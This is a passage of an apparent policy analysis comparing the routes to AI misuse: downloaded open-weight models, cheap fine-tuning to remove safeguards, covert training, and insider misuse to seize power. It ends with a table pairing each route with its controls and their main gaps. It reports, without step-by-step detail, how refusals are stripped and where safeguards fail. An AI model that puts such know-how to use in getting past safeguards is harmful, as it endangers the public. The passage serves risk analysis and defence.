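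Waiting for the open-weight model costs nothing and attracts no attention. By the earlier estimate, a secret frontier project would cost more than a billion dollars, and its final training run alone would take more than three months. If the organisation started on the day the closed model came out and needed more than about four months to prepare, it would probably finish after the open-weight model was released. Training gets cheaper each year, but too slowly to change this for most actors.

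The organisation can also adapt the model it downloads. Stephen Casper, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the *Harvard Gazette* (*Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, 2026) that fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards or improve its harmful skills would cost a few thousand dollars at most. He also thought an open-weight model might match the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026.

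Terrorists' past behaviour fits the argument. An article summarised in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Homeland Security News Wire) argues that they have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the US think tank CSIS, likewise expects extremists to exploit AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software.

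The most direct evidence comes from Nigeria. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* reports on a researcher's interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram in summer 2025 and early 2026. The former members described using leading AI models since 2023 to operate captured weapons, work out new tactics and study failed attacks. These self-reports don't establish how much the models improved the group's results. But the group had found uses for models built by others and had no need to train its own.

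The argument depends on developers continuing to publish capable models. If Z.ai and its competitors kept their best weights private, an attacker could have to wait years for another one. The argument also applies less to a state that already has a large AI programme, because the state doesn't have to start from nothing each time a rival releases a model.

### When an attacker can't wait

An attacker may need the capability before anyone else has it. This matters most in hacking, where defenders with the same model can find and repair the flaws an attacker hoped to use. An intelligence agency might therefore value a few months' lead. If a $1.4 billion training run bought a six-month lead, each month would cost about $230 million. A rich state might pay that for an important operation, though stealing a closed model or getting past the safeguards on a hosted one would probably be cheaper.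 The agency would also lose its lead if the project fell behind schedule.

Another reason to train a model is that no public one can do the job. A military may want a model that understands its own weapons, and a weapons laboratory may have unpublished measurements. In many cases they can fine-tune an open-weight model on this private data instead of training one from scratch. The argument for waiting is weakest for a narrow biological model, which may cost less than $1.5 million in computing to train and may never have a public equivalent. Filtering dangerous biology out of open-weight models slightly strengthens this reason to train, since a state with the right data would have to put the missing knowledge back itself.

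A government may also want to be independent of foreign suppliers. In June 2026, a US directive led Anthropic to switch off two Claude models worldwide, and any ministry that relied on them lost access. An open-weight model running on the government's own chips solves most of this problem, because no supplier can switch it off. But the developer may stop publishing new versions, and a government may suspect that a rival's model has a hidden loyalty.

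A government that wants independence doesn't necessarily want to do harm, and most such governments can train openly. They may not need a frontier model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that a substantial share of near-term cyber risk from AI comes from how organisations deploy and contain models. Any organisation can improve containment on its own machines without owning a frontier model.

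### Whether blocking one route increases the other

If most attackers rely on deployed models, restricting those models might push some attackers into covert training, but most would try easier options first. They could switch to another hosted model, as the operator of the biology platform did, or download an open-weight model and fine-tune it if necessary. Only an attacker with a great deal of money or a very narrow goal would have reason to train a model from scratch.

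No one is publicly known to have trained a model in secret because a provider refused to help them, though a state could easily hide that motive.

In the example, suppose new controls on both hosted and open-weight models cut small actors' access from 90% to 10%. Expected harm from deployed models falls by 0.8. Each extra percentage point in the states' chance of attempting covert training adds 0.5, so substitution would cancel the benefit if it raised that chance from 2% to 3.6%. The states would then be 80% more likely to try. Tighter safeguards on a commercial chatbot seem unlikely to have such a large effect on a state that can already download GLM-5.3.

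If all open-weight releases stopped, states could no longer wait for others to release models, and more of them would probably build their own. Many would do so openly, as companies in the United States and China already do. Regulators could see those projects, but the new models might leak, or their owners might publish them.

Restrictions on training can also push people towards using models that others have built. A laboratory that can't get enough chips has more reason to distil or steal somebody else's model, so tight limits on training make it more important to secure existing models.

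### Cyberattacks

In hacking, one person can have a model try the same attack on thousands of organisations, for a few dollars each, and needs only a few successes. This makes deployed models, especially open-weight ones, the main concern for ordinary crime. Casper thinks that models at the level of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol may already be able to run large coordinated attacks on important infrastructure or companies.

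Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, so the relative timing of attack and defence matters more than whether attackers eventually get the capability. That may be why Lambert saw little change in the first weeks after GLM-5.3's release.

Covert training matters more for espionage or sabotage by a state. The state could use a secretly trained model to find flaws that defenders' models have missed, and save them for a crisis. The victims might not find out until then, so even a large secret advantage could leave almost no trace in the current record of attacks.

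### Biological attacks

Biological attacks are likely to be much rarer than cyberattacks, but a single one could kill millions. Righetti's middle estimate is 2.5 million deaths if an attack turns into an epidemic. Biological defences also take much longer to put in place. A company can send out a browser update in days, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested and distributed.

People without a laboratory or much training mostly depend on deployed models. A state programme may gain more from a narrow model trained on its own measurements, and neither a provider nor a compute threshold would stop it from training one.

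An open-weight release would be especially harmful if the model passed the threshold in Righetti's scenario, because nobody could withdraw it. If the annual chance of an epidemic stayed at 1%, the chance of at least one over ten years would be almost 10%, compared with about 1.5% at the original annual rate of 0.15%. Better defences could lower the annual chance during that time, while better laboratory tools could raise it.

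### Seizing power

The two routes are hardest to tell apart when the person misusing the model controls it. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, divides misuse into two kinds. In the first, AI lets people who are now weak do great damage that is hard to defend against, as when a small terrorist group makes a biological weapon. In the second, AI gives people who are already powerful much more power over everyone else. A head of government might use it to stage a coup or watch the whole population, and a company's chief executive might use it to take control of a country.

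Refusals, classifiers and account bans are designed for misuse through open deployment. They do little against a chief executive who can order staff to remove them, or a government that takes over the company. Better security doesn't solve the problem either, because these people have permission to use the model and don't have to steal it.

If the ordinary version of a model refuses to help plan a coup, a leader would still need a version that wasn't trained to refuse, and the company could require several people to approve access to it. They might withhold approval or tell somebody outside the company. This protection works only if the leader can't dismiss them all or quietly change the rules, so it needs outside auditors, records the leader can't alter and legal protection for whistleblowers.

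Compute rules do little if the leader runs a company that trains frontier models legally, because regulators would see a declared training run of the expected size. They would have to look at who could use the finished model, what it was trained to do and whether the company had disclosed all its versions.

The formula also works poorly here. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten people are in a position to seize power with AI, each has a 0.1% chance of trying, all have access, 1% of attempts succeed, and the harm is 10,000. The total is 1.0, the same as for covert training in the first example. But nobody can measure a one-in-a-thousand chance that a particular leader will attempt a coup, and the harm could last for generations. Changing the estimate of either the chance of an attempt or the harm by a factor of ten would make this the largest risk in the comparison or one of the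 smallest.

The risk from many attackers with little power should therefore be treated separately from the risk from a few people with a lot of it. A developer can have excellent safeguards against terrorists and still concentrate dangerous power within the company. Keeping the strongest models private can even increase that concentration, which is one of the better arguments for wider access. Kapoor and colleagues list spreading decision-making power as one benefit of open-weight models, because people outside the developer can decide how a model behaves.

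### Which model a first major attack would use

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Casper, Kamachee and colleagues on 15 October 2026, examines how the first major terrorist attack using AI might happen. It covers cyber, biological and chemical attacks, describes two hypothetical scenarios and ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

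Casper told the Harvard Gazette that he expects a major attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. The paper counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He thinks credible risks could emerge within months or a year or two, if they haven't already.

He reasons that developers can make closed models very secure if they use every available layer of protection. One layer is refusal training, which at its best uses more than a million chip-hours to find weaknesses automatically and train the model to resist them. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, that would cost about $2 million, a tiny share of a frontier model's budget. A closed model's developer with poor safeguards has therefore mostly chosen not to invest in them, while an open-weight model's developer has fewer reliable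 protections available.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2026) similarly predicts that open-weight models will drive many of the risks that don't threaten humanity's survival. It argues that these models generally get less scrutiny than those of the large laboratories and are highly effective despite being less powerful.

Unprotected models are easy to get. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* describes tests of more than 130 models by Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit. Versions with their refusals removed failed every time. Meta's small Llama 3.1 model scored 97 out of 100 on the group's safety test, and about 3 after someone had removed its refusals. In late September, Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 collections of files advertised as uncensored or without safeguards.

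However, the ordinary open-weight models scored about as well as the closed ones. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the models. Its test measures whether a model provides what someone asked for, not whether that person could act on it. In terms of the formula, the study is good evidence about access but little evidence about attempts or success.

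Former Boko Haram members said they had used leading AI systems, which is some evidence that attackers will not avoid the big providers. Convenience may matter more to such groups than the quality of a model's safeguards. The US Government Accountability Office also reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. A well-known hosted model could therefore be used in a major attack, even if its developer has invested heavily in safeguards. The attacks in Nigeria had not reached the scale of the mass-casualty events that AI companies warn about.

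Casper's prediction leaves out secretly trained models, which is reasonable for attacks by terrorists. But it doesn't rule out the use of such a model in an attack by a state or in a seizure of power, which the paper didn't set out to cover. The prediction may also be hard to check, because a provider's records can show that someone used a hosted model, but not that someone ran an open-weight model on a private machine. The first attack that people can confidently link to AI may therefore involve a hosted model, even if an earlier attack involved an open-weight one.

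### Matching controls to routes

The table lists the main controls for each route and the gap an attacker is most likely to find.

| Route | Main controls | Most important gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Identity checks, refusals, classifiers, account reviews, approved access to the strongest models | Resellers, stolen keys and less protected providers |
| Open-weight model | Tests of a harmfully retrained version, filtered training data, staged release, rules for download and hosting sites | Nobody can recall the weights |
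| Fine-tuned open-weight model | Controls before release, checks by cloud companies | A small job on private chips is almost invisible |
| Distilled model | Limits on bulk use, protected reasoning, shared information about copiers | A narrow skill may take only a few thousand answers |
| Stolen model | Strong security for the weights, limits on data leaving the servers, checks on staff | The most capable states, and insiders |
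| Frontier model trained in secret | Chip tracking, customer checks, power monitoring, satellite searches, whistleblowers | A state with its own chips and loyal staff |
| Narrow model trained in secret | Controls on dangerous data, screening of DNA orders | Computing needs too small to notice |
| Misuse by the people in charge | Several people approving access, outside audits, whistleblower protection | Leaders may be able to remove the checks |

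No control covers more than a few rows of the table well. Controls on deployed models are easier to start with, because a provider can improve a classifier this month without waiting for an international treaty. They also reach most of the small actors who could not train a model themselves.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2025 that trying to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading is the wrong long-term approach to misuse, because governments would need increasingly intrusive controls as each capability gets cheaper. She proposed that society adapt in the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Software companies could repair flaws, and companies that make DNA to order could check requests for dangerous sequences.

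Adaptation has a great advantage over most of the controls in the table because repairing a flaw blocks attacks that rely on it, whichever model the attacker uses. In the first example, halving everyone's chance of success would cut the combined expected harm from 1.9 to 0.95, while halving small actors' access would cut it only to 1.45. Adaptation would still work if detection failed and a state trained a model in secret.

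Adaptation needs time, though, and the recent lag in hacking has been only a few months. That may be enough to update a browser but not to replace old equipment in hospitals and water companies, or to stockpile vaccines. Access controls, delayed releases and better security for weights can extend the time, so Toner's approach still needs some of the measures that slow proliferation. Adaptation also offers less protection against a government that uses AI against its own population, because the government may control the defences too.

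MIRI's researchers would go much further and prevent anyone from training more powerful models, under the international limits described earlier. Their argument is strongest for a capability so dangerous that no later control would be good enough. If nobody trains the model, nobody can jailbreak it, publish it, steal it or use it to seize power. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that waiting until release would be too late, because a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster. Once the weights were public, it could become effectively impossible to stop people using it. If the developer had shared the weights with only a few people, the authorities might be able to intervene, but confirming that no other copies existed would be extremely hard.

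Strict compute limits would block useful research along with dangerous projects, and would do nothing about existing models such as GLM-5.3. They would also need the agreement of the United States and China, which currently compete to build better models. A strict ban would make a successful secret project more valuable, because its owner might be the only one with such a model. Someone who broke the ban could no longer expect an open-weight model to appear within months, and defenders would have no equally strong model to help them prepare. A compute limit strict enough to prevent the most dangerous models would therefore need much better detection than inspectors have today.
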